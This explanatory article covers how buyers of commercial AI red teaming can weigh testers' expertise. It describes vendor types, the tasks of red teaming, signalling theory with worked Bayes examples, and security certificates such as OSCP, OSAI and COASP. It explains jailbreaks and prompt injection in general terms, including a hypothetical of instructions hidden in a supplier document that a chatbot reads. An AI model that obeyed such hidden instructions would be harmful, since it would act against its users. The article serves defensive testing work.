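# Verifiable signals of tester expertise in commercial AI red teaming

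## What does an AI red teamer do, and where does expertise matter?

AI red teaming means attacking or probing an AI system to find harmful or insecure behaviour before others do. The name comes from older exercises in which a friendly team plays the enemy. According to *AI Red Teaming*, a guidance page from the software-security non-profit OWASP, conventional red teams test whether an attacker can get into a system, while AI red teams test whether an attacker can make it act against its own constraints.

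Many companies hire outsiders for AI red teaming. The vendor is the firm that sells the work, and the tester is the individual who does it. Buyers can rarely judge a tester's skill directly, so they rely on signals. A signal is a checkable fact about a person, such as a certificate, a degree or a competition placing, that is more common among skilled testers than among unskilled ones. How useful a signal is depends on what the tester has to do, and the job has several quite different parts.

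### What buyers pay for, and who sells it

A buyer usually pays for a period of testing on one system and a written report of the results. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* gives prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. Buyers' goals also differ. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says commercial developers may care most about product safety, while organisations that put national security first may care mostly about harm to society at large. It adds that national-security concerns drove earlier red teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.

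Five kinds of organisation supply this work. Security consultancies have added AI to the penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts) they already sold. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* is a "primarily manual" test of how a language model interacts with the web applications around it. The company's list of typical attacks, which it says is not exhaustive, includes leaked data, exceeded permissions and bypassed restrictions, but not factually wrong advice.

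Gray Swan, a specialist AI testing firm, runs an online Arena where people compete to break models. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* offers buyers a team of top performers from that network of more than 15,000 people, chosen for "demonstrated results, not resumes". For high-risk and regulated fields, the firm also promises testers with subject-matter expertise.

HackerOne built its business on bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Its *H1 AI Red Teaming* service combines security researchers with automated attacking agents. In a HackerOne sales brief, one customer reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours testing in a single challenge, an average of roughly eleven hours each. A buyer can hardly vet that many testers individually.

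SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, publishes scores on biology tests for models from nine companies, and says the leading developers cite its evaluations in the documents they release with new models. Much of this is benchmarking, which uses fixed questions or tasks that anyone can rerun. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes benchmarks from red-team exercises, in which people (usually experts) probe the model and adapt as they go. Signature Science, a science contractor, is closer to an ordinary red-teaming vendor. In *National Security*, it advertises red teaming that draws on practising chemists and biologists with their own laboratories.

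Finally, data-labelling companies employ large numbers of people to write and grade the examples on which developers train models. Scale AI's red team produces adversarial data and runs evaluations for major developers, on subjects from political bias to CBRN. Its competitor Labelbox promises in *Red teaming* to redo the work free of charge if the data falls short of the buyer's standards. This guarantee protects only buyers who can tell good adversarial data from bad, which many buyers cannot do.

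### Five tasks, one chatbot

Suppose a company that sells cleaning and maintenance chemicals puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether two products can be stored in the same cupboard. The chatbot answers, fluently and without hedging, that they can, but according to their safety sheets, the two products should be kept apart.

The first task is to choose realistic threats, which here means thinking to ask about cupboards. The result is a threat model, which describes the system, the people who will use or attack it, what could go wrong and who would suffer. CSET's survey of red-teaming tools describes a similar case that involves no attacker. A general chatbot with some knowledge of the law gives false advice to users with no legal training, who act on it and face fines or court sanctions. A tester with a pure security background might spend the whole engagement on the chemical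 company's customer records and never ask about the cupboard, because seeing that risk takes some knowledge of how people store chemicals outside a laboratory and which mistakes injure them.

Vague instructions make the problem worse. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records a speaker's review of six red-teaming exercises in the technology industry. Their threat models were often very broad, apparently to encourage wide exploration, but the speaker warned that this can instead draw testers towards whatever is easy to explore. Buyers can also skip threat modelling without noticing. NCC Group's *Artificial Intelligence*, a second consultancy's catalogue, lists it as a separate service from red teaming.

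Getting past safeguards is the part of the job that most people picture. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. If the developer had trained the chatbot to decline storage questions and point to the safety sheet, a conversation that got it to answer one anyway would be a jailbreak. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, to make it act against its user. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a supplier's document that the chatbot consults before it recommends a product.

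Both require a feel for how models fail, patience over long conversations and a lot of inventiveness, but little chemistry. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target, so stock attacks are a poor substitute. Finding the cupboard failure may not require this task at all, because an ordinary customer produced it with a polite question.

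Elicitation means getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do. It goes further than jailbreaking, because a model that has stopped refusing can still give a superficial answer to a question that lacks detail, and a tester who stops there will underrate it. With the chatbot, elicitation would mean asking about the same two products in many phrasings and over many sessions, adding the details a real customer would add, and then supplying the safety sheet to see whether the answer changes. If the answer is correct once the sheet is supplied, the fault is probably in what the system looks up, and the model itself may be sound. Much of the skill is experience with models, but the tester also needs to know the subject well enough to choose the right follow-up questions.

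The next step is harm judgement, which means deciding whether the answer is correct, complete and dangerous. A generalist (a paid tester or data labeller without training in the field) would find the cupboard answer clear and courteous, and would quite likely pass it. A specialist, with training or work experience in the field, would see that it is wrong and know whether the result would be a bad smell or would send someone to hospital. Generalists can also make the opposite mistake and flag an answer that sounds alarming but is true and harmless. Mistakes matter more in high-severity domains, the fields in which misuse could cause mass harm (here biological, chemical, nuclear and serious cyber risk). There the judge has to distinguish an answer that would help an attacker from one that only appears to.

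Vendors increasingly use another AI model to make this judgement. Over half of the evaluation tools that CSET examined used AI scorers, none explicitly provided for human scoring, and CSET found no discussion of the scores' reliability in the tools' documentation. SecureBio reports that frontier models now beat human-expert baselines on its biology tests, which strengthens the case for AI scorers in at least that field. But a high test score doesn't show that a model can grade reliably. CSET cautions that an AI system that appears to know a subject often fails to apply that knowledge when performing a task, and that one AI may miss another's mistake. A buyer who relies on an AI scorer would want its scores on a sample of answers checked against a specialist's.

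Reporting is the last task. RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), a consultant's field guide, sets a minimum record for each finding: the exact input, the system's version and configuration, the full output, the conditions of access and the class of harm. With that record, an engineer could ask the chatbot the cupboard question again after a fix and check whether the fix worked. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* would add a list of the threats that nobody tested, because "coverage gaps are findings". A careful generalist can learn to do all of this except rate severity, which depends on sound judgement about the harm.

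Training in the subject matters most for choosing threats and judging harm, somewhat for elicitation, and little for the rest of the work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a similar distinction between technical teams, which are best placed to investigate a model's vulnerabilities, and domain specialists, who are best placed to evaluate real-world impact. The distinction is less clear in cyber testing, where the subject is itself a form of attack. Even so, getting a model to write malicious code and judging whether that code would work are separate skills, and a tester may have only one.

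One person need not do all five tasks. A vendor can pair a skilled jailbreaker with a chemist, or have a labelling workforce do most of the probing and a specialist judge the results, although how well labelling workforces perform on such material is an empirical question. It is useful for a buyer to ask who did each task, because a jailbreaker's competition medal is little evidence that the person who graded the chemistry was qualified to do so.

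### Testers and uplift subjects

Uplift studies deliberately recruit people who lack expertise and measure how much better they do a task with a model than without it. In biology, the fear behind these studies is that a model could substitute for years of training. The published summary of a SecureBio researcher's talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, calls this "novice uplift", the possibility that people without doctoral-level training could create new pandemic threats.

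The subjects of such a study are therefore meant to be novices. An expert who could do the task unaided would show little improvement, and the experiment would understate the danger. The subjects don't judge whether the model's answers were right. Designing the task and marking the results requires specialists. In the chemical company's case, the subject would be a new warehouse hand who follows the chatbot's advice, and the tester would be the person who knows what the warehouse hand should have done.

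Red teamers and uplift-study participants are easy to mix up in a sales pitch. Testing with ordinary users is a sensible design for an uplift study but a weak selling point for a red team in a high-severity domain. The roles overlap somewhat, because a red teamer may need to imitate a beginner. SecureBio, in comments to NIST, recommended red-teaming exercises that assess the risk from a diverse set of actors. A specialist can imitate a novice fairly well by asking naive questions and then judging the replies, but a novice can't judge the replies to a specialist's questions.

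### Why look at people at all?

The tester's background matters less when a report contains a serious finding with a full transcript. The buyer can rerun the input, see the failure and, if necessary, pay a chemist for an hour to confirm that the system's advice was wrong. If the report contains no findings, the buyer can't tell from it whether the system is safe or the tester is weak.

CSET compares AI red teaming to hiring a team to break into a bank vault. If they get in, the vault has a flaw. If they fail, that is some evidence that the security works. The strength of that evidence depends on the team and its equipment. CSET adds that testing the vault with lockpicks won't show whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the door.

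As a hypothetical example, suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw. A strong tester would find such a flaw 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If the strong tester reports no flaw, the chance that one exists falls to about 17%. If the weak tester submits an identical report, the chance falls only to about 44%.

Gray Swan's *AI Red Teaming* acknowledges that red teaming "can't prove a system is safe" and can only build evidence about how hard the system is to break. To weigh that evidence, a buyer needs some idea of who did the testing. CSET lists the usual substitutes for direct knowledge of someone's expertise (education, career experience, research impact and reputation among peers) and calls them noisy but still useful for deciding whom to trust. Gray Swan and Signature Science each advertise the signal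 that suits the task they do best. Gray Swan advertises results instead of résumés, while Signature Science leads with current laboratory practice.

### OWASP's vendor criteria

OWASP (2026) released its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* on 4 February, a public checklist to help buyers tell meaningful adversarial testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offers. It covers simple systems, such as chatbots, and advanced ones, such as agents that call other software or work together.

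Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes OWASP's lists for screening vendors. Good signs include reproducible attacks over several turns of conversation, custom tests that yield novel findings, reports that tie technical failures to business impact, and human verification of high-severity findings. Warning signs include stock jailbreak libraries passed off as original work, claims of one-click testing or complete coverage, and a focus on the model's text when the system can also take actions. OWASP also wants buyers to demand specific answers about how the vendor stores and isolates sensitive data, and transparent metrics, such as the jailbreak success rate, instead of scores nobody can reproduce.

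The German penetration-testing firm usd (2026) calls the guide solid but objects to its strong focus on automated tools, which the firm says cannot yet match creative, context-aware work by experienced people. The firm has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit because these criteria concern the vendor's methods, outputs and data handling. Neither OWASP's summary of the guide nor these two accounts of it mention any certificate, degree or track record that an individual tester should have, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models does address evaluators' qualifications.

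Human verification comes closest, but Help Net Security's account doesn't specify who should do it. A vendor's employee could confirm that the chemical company's chatbot gave the cupboard answer, reproduce it ten times, and log every run without knowing that the answer was wrong.

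## How much should a credential or a record change a buyer's mind?

OWASP's criteria don't specify how much weight buyers should give a tester's certificate or track record. Employers have much the same problem when they read job applications, and economists have studied it since the 1970s. Their work suggests that a credential can be good evidence of skill even if the course taught nothing, and that it can stop being good evidence even if the exam stays the same.

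### Why a signal has to cost something

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays before learning how productive the person is. Applicants can spend time and money on things the employer can see, such as education. But a signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if getting it is less of a burden, in money, time and effort, for the good ones. If the burden is the same for everyone, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

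The paper gives an example with two groups of workers, one that produces 1 unit of value for the employer and one that produces 2. Each level of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, and it doesn't make anyone better at the job. The employer pays 2 to workers who reach a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

Suppose that level is 1.5. A less productive worker who reached it would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and so does better to skip education and take the wage of 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so gets the education. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive turns out to be true. The same happens at any required level between 1 and 2. Both kinds of worker get the education if the level is below 1, and neither does if it is above 2.

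In this example, if AI help halves the cost for the less productive workers and does nothing for the others, both groups have the same cost and no bar can separate them. If it cuts both groups' costs to a quarter, a bar between 4 and 8 works as well as the old one did. Examiners can therefore keep a credential informative by making it harder if AI lowers costs proportionally for everyone, but this may not work if AI mainly helps the unskilled.

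Two studies of Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs, examined a hiring signal before and after this kind of change. Workers there apply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs, using a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 price cut, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models came into wide use, tailoring no longer predicted completion.

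Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the months around April 2023, when the platform gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal in one click. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a callback from the employer fell by 52%. Workers who had written the least tailored proposals gained most from the tool, the pattern that ruins a signal in Spence's example. The correlation also fell for proposals written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell them apart. People who earn a certificate honestly could lose out in the same way once others can get it with AI help.

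Employers on the platform responded by giving more weight to reputation scores, which summarise a worker's past jobs and are harder to fake. This may not have helped them much, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible facts about a worker explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. In their simulation of a market where proposals carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the tool's launch, although they call that result preliminary. Cover letters are also much easier to automate than a supervised exam, so effects of this size may not carry over to security certificates.

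In Spence's model, employers eventually see how productive each recruit is and revise their beliefs about education accordingly. But a buyer of AI red teaming whose tester reports no flaws may never learn whether the tester missed any, so mistaken faith in a certificate can last through many engagements.

### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far a signal should move a buyer's estimate. In its odds form:

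odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of skilled testers who have the signal divided by the share of unskilled testers who have it. A ratio of 1 means the signal doesn't help a buyer tell the two groups apart.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of available testers are skilled, and that 60% of the skilled but only 20% of the rest hold a certain certificate. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. The odds that a random tester is skilled are 3 to 7. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 9 to 7 for a certificate holder, or a 56% chance. Among 100 testers, 18 skilled and 14 unskilled people would hold the certificate, and 18 out of 32 is also 56%.

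Now suppose AI help lets 50% of unskilled testers obtain the certificate, while skilled testers hold it as often as before. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the probability that a holder is skilled falls to 34%, barely above the buyer's initial 30%, because there are now 35 unskilled holders and still only 18 skilled ones.

The share of available testers who are skilled matters too. If it were only 10%, someone holding the original certificate, with its ratio of 3, would have just a 25% chance of being skilled. A buyer recruiting from an open online platform should therefore draw a different conclusion from the same certificate than one recruiting from a small professional network.

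A second signal with a ratio of 3 would raise 56% to 79%, provided it is independent of the first. The two are independent if, among skilled testers, those with the certificate are no more likely than the others to have the second signal, and the same is true among unskilled testers. If everyone who holds the certificate automatically gets a digital badge as well, the figure stays at 56% when the badge is counted.

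Most real pairs of signals fall in between. Suppose 12 of the 18 skilled holders and 8 of the 14 unskilled holders have also passed another exam on similar material. Among people who already hold the first certificate, the second has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so it raises the probability that a holder is skilled from 56% to 60%. A buyer who treated it as independent evidence with a ratio of 3 would wrongly arrive at 79%. A long list of similar certificates is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

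These probabilities affect how much a clean report is worth. The table combines them with the earlier hypothetical of a 50% chance of a serious flaw, which a skilled tester finds 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20%.

| What the buyer knows about the tester | Chance the tester is skilled | Chance of a serious flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 38% |
| No certificate | 18% | 41% |
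| Certificate, ratio 3 | 56% | 32% |
| Certificate after AI help, ratio 1.2 | 34% | 37% |
| Certificate and an independent signal, both ratio 3 | 79% | 24% |

Even a fairly good certificate lowers the figure in the last column only from 38% to 32%, compared with 17% for a tester known to be skilled. On these numbers, checking credentials helps a buyer somewhat, but a clean report from a well-credentialed tester still leaves a lot of risk.

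A missing credential is evidence against a tester only to the extent that skilled testers usually have it. Kurlat and Scheuer (2019), in *Signaling to Experts*, extended Spence's model to employers who can partly judge ability for themselves. In their model, some able workers don't bother with the signal, and the better-informed employers hire them at a profit. The organisers of a US study of foodborne illness did not require members of their expert panels to have publications, because this could have excluded qualified people who rarely publish (*Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*). A buyer who insists on a particular certificate may lose good testers in the same way.

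### Do highly regarded experts perform better?

In some fields, researchers have measured how well experts' standing predicts their accuracy by testing them on questions with known answers.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, compared status with accuracy among 123 professionals at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, in subjects from public health to weed ecology. After brief introductions, participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and each other to answer relevant factual questions. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed the answers as a group, and answered again. The researchers measured status by the average rating each person received from the others, and accuracy by how far the person's best guesses were from the truth.

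Status correlated with years of experience in every workshop (0.49 to 0.84). People's ratings of themselves agreed closely with everyone else's, even in groups of near strangers who had heard about a minute of introduction from each person. But status was a poor guide to accuracy. The correlations between the two ran from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where a positive figure means that higher-status people were more accurate. None was statistically significant. The paper concludes that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

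That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 participants, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. In five of the six correlations after discussion, higher-status people tended to be more accurate, and their simple average is 0.21. If this reflects a real effect, roughly 57% of people with above-average status would also have above-average accuracy, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Status is therefore probably weak evidence of accuracy.

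Most of the participants were also professionals in the field the questions covered. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally outperform laypeople on factual questions within their own subject. A relevant degree may therefore be quite useful for telling a specialist from a generalist but nearly useless for choosing between two specialists.

Later work points in a similar direction. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports on 76 people who answered questions about natural resource management. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy by title, type of employer or age. They found some evidence that the 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture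 Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions, and the only two with good calibration were surgical residents, who are doctors still in training. Nine people are too few to show that juniors do better, but a buyer choosing from this group by seniority would have passed over the two well-calibrated participants.

There is more evidence on work history. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled 81 samples of workers across many jobs. The correlation between experience before hiring and later job performance was 0.06, based on 44 samples and 11,785 people. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised it to just 0.07. By the same rough conversion as before, this is a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, lower than that of the AI-devalued certificate in the invented example.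 Employers had already decided to hire most of these people, and they rarely hire anyone without a relevant background for specialist work, so the figure doesn't show that a layperson can judge chemistry as well as a chemist can. It does suggest that a buyer shouldn't pay much more for a tester with fifteen years of experience than for one with five.

### Where experience does help

Weather forecasters get better with experience. Burgman and colleagues attribute improvement in such fields to feedback that is direct, personal, unambiguous and immediate. A forecaster, for example, predicts rain under her own name and learns within days whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people can learn accurate lessons from experience only if the task is predictable. Their example is an astrologer who reasons consistently about something unrelated to results.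 This research is weaker support for credentials than for experience, because credentials record experience only indirectly.

AI red teaming includes some work with quick feedback and some with almost none. Someone trying to jailbreak a model sees within seconds whether it refused, and can try hundreds of variations in a week. Practice should therefore improve jailbreakers fairly quickly, and a record of recent practice should be a reasonably good signal of skill. Someone judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help an attacker gets almost no feedback, because nobody can responsibly test the procedure. A biologist may have had plenty of feedback on ordinary laboratory work, which should help with the parts of the judgement that resemble that work. But years of grading dangerous-looking answers could make a person more confident without making them more accurate.

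Cyber testing is closer to forecasting, since an attack on a test system either works or doesn't. Even so, years of experience may be the wrong measure of expertise. In a doctoral dissertation on how people find software vulnerabilities, Votipka reports that experts and non-experts follow much the same process but differ in the variety of their security experience.

In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a different kind of test for judgements with no known right answer. They argue that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their index, CWS (Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau), divides a measure of discrimination by a measure of inconsistency. A buyer could show a tester the same set of chatbot answers twice, in a different order, and ask for a danger rating out of 10 each time.

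Suppose two judges each rate the same three answers twice. The first gives them 2, 5 and 9, then 3, 5 and 8. The second gives them 4, 6 and 5, then 7, 3 and 6. A common way to calculate the index is to divide the variance between answers by the variance between repeats, which gives the first judge about 55 and the second about 0.2. The second judge is close to guessing. The first is consistent but could still be wrong, for example by rating every long answer as dangerous. A low score is therefore a stronger reason to reject a tester than a high score is to hire one.

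The evidence for the index is mixed. Weiss and Shanteau used it to separate experts from non-experts in two studies. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins applied it to qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students. They found no significant difference between the groups and no link with flight experience. A second study with a modified task found a link, which suggests that the index depends heavily on the choice of cases.

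Questions with known answers are better where the buyer can get them. The organisers of the foodborne-illness panels wrote 14 such questions from unpublished data, so that experts couldn't have read the answers. A buyer of AI red teaming could similarly ask a trusted specialist to prepare a few model answers containing errors and see whether the tester catches them. The buyer could also ask several specialists to rate the same answer separately, discuss it and rate it again. In five of the six workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, the group's average after discussion did about as well as the most highly regarded member, or better.

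### Four tests for any signal

Most buyers won't test every tester, so they will still have to read CVs. Four questions can help them estimate whether a signal's likelihood ratio is closer to 1 or to 10.

A credential or record should count for more when it is relevant to the task. Spence pointed out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because the difficulty of acquiring it may depend on one ability and not another. A chemistry doctorate is strong evidence of skill at judging the cupboard answer, because it is very hard to earn without understanding chemistry. It is weak evidence of skill at jailbreaking, because someone can earn it without ever having used a chatbot. A buyer should therefore decide which task the person will do before looking at their qualifications.

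A credential or record should change a buyer's mind more if it is much harder to earn for an unskilled person using current AI tools than for a skilled person. Ticking a box marked "expert" on a crowd platform takes no effort for either. A supervised practical exam is much harder for an unskilled person to pass than an unsupervised one, where the candidate can paste the questions into a model. Online contests have a similar problem. Candidates may also lie about holding a credential, a risk the buyer can reduce by checking with the issuer.

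Skills in attacking models go out of date as developers change their safeguards, which is a reason to prefer recent evidence. But AI tools can also make a signal less informative over time. On Freelancer.com, a carefully tailored proposal was evidence of ability in 2021 but no longer was in 2024. An older certificate may therefore be less relevant to current systems but may also have been harder to fake, so a buyer should consider both its date and what AI tools could do then.

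A vendor's well-known client, published attack or contest win is evidence about the people who did the work rather than about the firm, and some of those people may have left. Van Iddekinge and colleagues, summarising their research for a London School of Economics blog, warn that a past job doesn't show how well someone performed in it, and that experience in one organisation doesn't necessarily lead to good performance in another. Past employment at a famous laboratory therefore shows only that the laboratory hired the tester. A buyer can ask what the individual did, and whether the vendor could still make the same claim if that person resigned.

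## What do security certificates show about someone who tests AI systems?

A security certificate names one person and has a date, so it is easier to interpret than a vendor's client list. Buyers will mostly see three kinds: general penetration-testing certificates, newer ones for attacking AI systems, and badges or letters for finishing a course. The better ones are good evidence that someone can break into computer systems, but none of those described here tests whether someone can judge harm in biology or chemistry.

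### General penetration-testing certificates

The OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) is a hands-on certificate from OffSec, a security training company. According to the company's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, revised April 2026), candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines on a private network, then another 24 hours to submit a report on how they did it. Three of the machines are standalone and worth 20 points each, half for getting in and half for taking full control. The other three form a small Windows network worth 40 points, where candidates start with a working username and password.

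The pass mark is 70 out of 100, and candidates can reach it in several ways. One candidate might take over all three standalone machines and only the first machine on the Windows network, while another takes over the whole Windows network and gains only a foothold on each standalone machine. Two certificate holders may therefore have shown rather different skills. The guide describes no AI systems among the targets.

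The OSCP+ exam has no formal prerequisites. OffSec's *OSCP+ Standalone Exam* offers two attempts for $1,699 to people who haven't taken the course. The evidence comes from passing the exam, so skipping the course doesn't make the certificate weaker.

Candidates who have passed since 1 November 2024 get two titles, the OSCP and the OSCP+. OffSec's *Everything You Need to Know About the OSCP+* explains that the only difference is that the OSCP lasts for life and the OSCP+ expires after three years. A CV that lists only the OSCP may therefore belong to someone who passed before that date or let the "+" lapse. Holders can renew the OSCP+ by passing another qualifying OffSec exam at the same level or higher, so a current "+" doesn't always mean the holder has retaken the original exam. Some schemes also accredit penetration-testing companies, but that accreditation is evidence about the firm,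 not the tester it assigns.

### The AI certificates launched in 2026

The same company now offers the OffSec AI Red Teamer certificate (OSAI). OffSec's *OSAI Advanced AI Red Teaming AI-300 Pre-Release Offer FAQ* confirms that the course came out on 31 March 2026, and OffSec's press release, *Introducing OSAI* (2026), followed on 16 June. The earliest exam date OffSec opened was 15 July, so a CV that claims a pass from that spring needs an explanation. The exam lasts 24 hours, with a further 24 for the report. Anyone who passes gets both the OSAI, which OffSec says never expires, and the OSAI+, which lasts three years.

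The exam simulates a company network of ten machines. Six of them form two separate three-machine routes into the network, which meet at the server that controls its logins. Another machine is separate from both routes and has an AI weakness. The last two have no deliberate weaknesses and are worth no points. OffSec awards 15 points for each AI target, 10 for each conventional one and 5 for the login server.

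These values add up to the stated total of 100 only if four of the six machines on the two routes are AI targets. The conventional targets and the login server are then worth 25 points together. The pass mark is 75, so a candidate who earns all 25 must still score on at least four of the five AI targets, and can't pass by conventional penetration testing alone.

The eleven modules in OffSec's syllabus (2026) cover AI agents, systems that look up documents before answering, tampered models and datasets, and the servers that models run on. These topics would all be relevant if the cleaning-products company's chatbot could read customer files or place orders. None of the modules covers how to tell whether an answer about chemicals is dangerous, so someone could earn the certificate without knowing which products to keep apart.

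EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* describes a rival certificate, COASP, which launched on 15 March 2026. The six-hour exam has 65 multiple-choice questions and five practical tasks. If all 70 items counted equally, a candidate could score 93% without completing any of the practical tasks. EC-Council doesn't give the weighting or the pass mark on its programme page, so a buyer should ask for both before treating COASP as proof of practical skill.

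The ten COASP modules contain about nine hours of teaching, plus 30 lab exercises. OffSec's *AI-300* lists 50 to 100 hours of content. COASP covers a wider range of subjects, including attacks on image and audio models and incident investigation, so each gets less time. Prompt injection, jailbreaking and related attacks share one 50-minute module.

Certificates with similar names can also cover different subjects. SANS's *SEC536* course prepares students for the GAIPT certificate, which covers penetration testing of AI systems. Its *SEC535* course leads to the GOAA certificate, which covers using AI to attack other targets. A GOAA holder may be a capable attacker but hasn't necessarily tested a model.

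### Course-completion badges

Finishing a course is much weaker evidence of expertise than passing a proctored exam. Students who skip the OSAI exam can still get a completion letter from OffSec if they submit correct answers to 80% of the lab exercises in each topic. The course is self-paced, and a student could get the lab answers from a friend or a chatbot. The letter is some evidence that the student is interested in the subject and perhaps knows the terms.

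A buyer should read the wording on a CV closely, because someone who never took the exam, or who failed it, can still truthfully write "completed AI-300" or "trained in COASP."

| | OSCP+ | OSAI+ | COASP | AI-300 completion letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Six machines and a report | Ten machines (eight scored) and a report | 65 multiple-choice questions, 5 practical tasks | None |
| Length | 23 h 45 min, then 24 h for the report | 24 h, then 24 h for the report | 6 h | Self-paced |
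| To pass | 70 of 100 points | 75 of 100 points | Ask EC-Council | 80% of labs in each topic |
| Proctored | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prerequisites | None | No formal ones, but the course assumes solid security basics | Basic security knowledge | Same course as OSAI+ |
| Chatbots in the exam | Banned | Encouraged | Ask EC-Council | No exam |
| Expiry | 3 years (OSCP: never) | 3 years (OSAI: never) | 120 education credits every 3 years | None given |
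| How to verify | Ask OffSec | Accredible record | Ask EC-Council | Ask OffSec |

OffSec issues OSAI certificates through Accredible, an online service. A buyer can ask to see the record there instead of accepting a PDF, but must still confirm that the person named in the record is the one doing the work.

### What a 24-hour proctored exam establishes

A pass is good evidence that the named candidate took the exam. Candidates show a government photo ID to the webcam, scan the room, share all their screens and display every running program. OffSec also bans phones and headphones at the desk and requires the webcam to stay on, even during breaks.

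These checks have gaps, partly because the exam is so long. The proctor can't hear the candidate, and other people may enter the room. OffSec allows candidates to sleep, take breaks and change location if they tell the proctor. A candidate who wanted outside help would have more opportunities to get it than in a two-hour exam at a test centre. But an unskilled candidate would need a lot of help to get through several machines.

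A pass also shows that the candidate can find and exploit weaknesses in unfamiliar systems by a deadline. This is harder to fake than knowledge of memorized facts, and it resembles part of the job.

Certificates show less clearly whether a tester can write a good report. OffSec asks for every command, script and relevant output, in enough detail that a competent reader could copy and paste the steps, and it can award zero points for poor documentation. But candidates get 24 hours to submit the report after the proctored session ends, so the proctor can't confirm who wrote it. Copying and pasting is also an imperfect test for attacks on AI because, as OffSec's *OSCP to OSAI* (2026) points out, a model can respond differently to the same input on consecutive runs. A good AI report would therefore include how many times the tester tried an attack and how often it worked.

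### What the exam leaves untested

Candidates know that the exam network contains weaknesses, because nobody could pass otherwise. A tester on a real engagement doesn't know whether there are any to find, and has to decide when to stop looking. The two OSAI machines without deliberate weaknesses come closest to this, but candidates get no points for concluding that those machines are secure. The exam is therefore only indirect evidence of how far to trust a tester who reports finding no weaknesses.

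The examiner also chooses the goal, which is to take control of machines. Candidates don't have to ask what could go wrong for the people who use those machines. The course has a module on threat modelling, but it is about finding valuable assets and likely attack paths in an AI system.

The exam is also weak evidence of skill against the newest models. OffSec's *Cybersecurity Training in the Age of AI* (2026) says that technology usually moves first and training catches up, but that AI is challenging this pattern. Designing and checking an exam network takes time, so the exam will tend to lag behind the latest safeguards. For a new model, a record of recent attacks on similar models would be more relevant.

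Finally, working alone for 24 hours on a fixed set of targets is unlike a long engagement. Elicitation can take many sessions, and the tester may return to a promising answer days later or hand it to a colleague in another field. A tester who is good at quick exploitation may be poor at this slower work.

### Chatbots in the exam room

Issuers disagree about whether candidates should be able to use AI. OffSec banned ChatGPT from the OSCP exam early on, and the ban still applies to the OSCP+. ITPro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams* describes OffSec as the second major IT organisation to ban the chatbot. OffSec compares chatbots to help from another person, and says candidates would rely on them instead of applying their own method. It does permit search engines with built-in AI summaries.

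In a March 2026 article for OSCP holders, OffSec said the OSAI exam would exclude chatbots. Its current guide instead "strongly" encourages them at every stage and warns that candidates who don't use AI will probably find the exam extremely challenging.

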